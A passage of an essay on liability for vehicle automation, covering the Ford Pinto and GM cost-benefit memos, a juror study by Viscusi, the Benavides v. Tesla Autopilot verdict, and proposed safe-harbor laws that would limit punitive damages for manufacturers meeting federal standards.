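People who warn about such documents usually cite the Ford Pinto case, often inaccurately. In May 1972 another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing its driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 1981.

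The famous memo dates from 1973, after the crash. Two Ford analysts estimated the value of preventing fuel leaks when cars roll over, for a submission to NHTSA about a proposed rule:

- the benefit was 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700, or $49.5 million;
- the cost was $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137 million.

The figures covered vehicles from every American manufacturer, and the value of a life came from NHTSA. They did not cover rear-end collisions, the design of the Pinto or what Ford might owe in court. In "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz reported that the trial judge had not let Grimshaw's lawyers use the memo to support punitive damages.

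No federal standard for fuel leaks in rear-end collisions applied to the 1972 Pinto, so Ford's compliance with the existing standards did not show that the fuel tank was safe. The evidence before the jury included crash tests in which Pinto prototypes leaked fuel, and estimates that a set of improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank at well over 30 mph. The appeals court concluded from this evidence that Ford had weighed lives against profits.

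A similar memo hurt General Motors much more directly. In 1973 one of its engineers multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 and divided the result by 41 million cars, which came to about $2.40 per car. A Los Angeles jury saw the memo in 1999, in a case about six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, and awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

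The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to corporate risk analysis in "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000). Almost 500 jury-eligible adults read about a carmaker whose design had caused deaths by fire. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the lives it would save. This analysis did not protect the company from punitive damages, and participants tended to award more when the company had done it. Awards were also higher when the company had used the government's value of a life instead of a lower one based on court awards, although the higher value justifies more spending on safety. Viscusi suggested that the larger number served as an anchor, and that jurors thought a punishment had to exceed it to have any effect.

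The participants read short summaries on their own, without lawyers or group discussion, so the size of their awards is weak evidence about real trials. Exxon also partly funded the research in a 2002 book that reprinted the study, so the Supreme Court declined in 2008 to rely on that research. Still, the General Motors verdict suggests that the basic reaction is real.

Viscusi's participants did not give companies credit for using a regulator's number instead of their own. The SELF DRIVE text would make the problem more common, because it requires every safety case to include the manufacturer's acceptance criteria and has no rule to keep those criteria out of court.

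Victims benefit from the same documents. Cooper and Levy want records that show how a car's designers traded speed against accuracy, partly so that courts can distinguish a crash caused by that choice from one caused by a software bug or broken hardware. They also expect the records to make expert analysis after a crash cheaper. If companies stopped writing down their reasoning, the trade-off would still be in the software, and victims would have to pay an engineer to find it.

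### Benavides v. Tesla

An important recent verdict on automation concerned Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Autopilot. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a dropped phone while the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

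The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot had been on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the total.

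The jury did not have to explain how it weighed the evidence. Tesla has long claimed that Autopilot reduces crashes overall, but that claim would not have answered the accusation that the company let people use it in the wrong places. Tesla also complained that jurors had heard about unrelated crashes, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the ruling that upheld the verdict. Evidence of crashes in similar conditions can help show that a company knew of a danger, but it may also lead a jury to punish the company for harm to people who are not in the case.

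Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. In a July brief, the Chamber and its allies asked the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A similar argument failed in *The T.J. Hooper*. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama also want the verdict overturned, or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. If that cap applied to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $172 million. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement imposes the same cap (Electrek, 2026).

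The case is only indirect evidence of how the widow would fare. A human was supposed to be driving the Tesla, and no federal standard specified how Autopilot had to perform, so Tesla had no number to meet. The case does show that a jury can put most of the blame on a careless driver and still punish the manufacturer heavily.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

A safe harbor would protect any company that met the requirement. Members of Congress proposed a broad one on August 6, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* and its House companion would bar common-law claims that a vehicle should have exceeded the applicable federal standards. A statement on Capitol Releases lists the claims that would survive, including those for manufacturing defects, breach of warranty and failure to meet a federal standard.

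In May, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) had proposed nearly the same thing by changing "does not exempt" to "exempts" in the existing statute. The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill, included similar language, according to American Trucking Associations' *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026). The committee approved that bill 62 to 2. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) writes that the full House never voted on it and probably will not before the new Congress, but that the committee's likely next chair wants to use it as the starting point in 2027.

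Supporters mainly argue that companies need legal certainty. The trucking association says that NHTSA weighs engineering data, costs and public comments before setting a standard, while a jury judges with hindsight. Industry groups also object to facing different requirements from the courts of 50 states (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits*, 2026). For driverless cars, supporters also argue that fear of lawsuits delays a technology that saves lives. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the injury-lawsuit industry the biggest obstacle to safer cars. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's 271 million driverless miles without a safe harbor, though a smaller company may be less able to take the risk.

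The case against a safe harbor is that numbers become outdated. In 2024 a St. Louis jury awarded $462 million against Wabash, a trailer maker, after two men died when their car went under the back of a trailer. The judge later cut the award to about $120 million. Wabash said the trailer had met every regulation in force when it was built in 2004, but the federal strength requirement for rear guards dated from 1996, and NHTSA did not tighten it until 2022. Under a safe harbor, manufacturers would have had little legal reason to improve on it for 26 years. The numbers in Ford's memo are outdated too. The US Department of Transportation now values preventing a death at more than $13 million, or nearly $2 million in 1973 money. At that value, preventing the deaths alone would have justified the $137 million cost.

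A safe harbor can also protect a company in many situations its number doesn't cover. If NHTSA adopted a school-bus test and a company passed it, the company might be exempt from liability when its car failed to detect a bus half-hidden behind a truck. The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), which died in committee in March, would have created an even wider exemption. According to Legiplex's *Liability of Advanced Driving System Manufacturers and Developers* (2026), a victim would have needed clear and convincing evidence of a failing on a short list, such as a known manufacturing defect or a breach of federal safety standards. Because there is no federal standard for driving software, the exception for breaching federal standards would have been almost useless to the widow.

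Someone has to bear the loss when a car meets the required number and still kills a person whom a careful driver would not have killed. The fleet in the earlier example drives three billion miles a year and has ten deaths. If courts found the company liable for four of them at $5 million each, compensation would cost $20 million, or about two-thirds of a cent per mile. The company could add that to its fares without losing many customers. A single punitive award of $200 million would cost ten times as much, and nobody could predict when it would come. On these invented figures, most of the uncertainty that companies fear comes from punitive damages, not from the compensation that a victim's family needs.

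The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (2026) follows that division. Compliance with certain standards would prevent punitive damages but still allow compensation. The transport secretary could add other standards that balance competing safety risks, roughly the kind that blocked the claim in *Geier*.

Geistfeld proposes another intermediate approach, in which federally specified testing would satisfy the duty on driving performance. A legislature could copy the Texas presumption but make it expire after five years unless the regulator reviewed the number. It could also copy Britain and have an insurer pay first.

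Protection from punitive damages seems the easiest of these to justify, because it gives companies most of the certainty they want and takes no compensation from victims. It needs an exception for a company that knew the requirement failed to cover a deadly case and told nobody. If the robotaxi company's own simulations had shown the collision beside the van, and it had kept the result from the regulator, meeting the 20 km/h rule would be a poor reason to spare it punitive damages.
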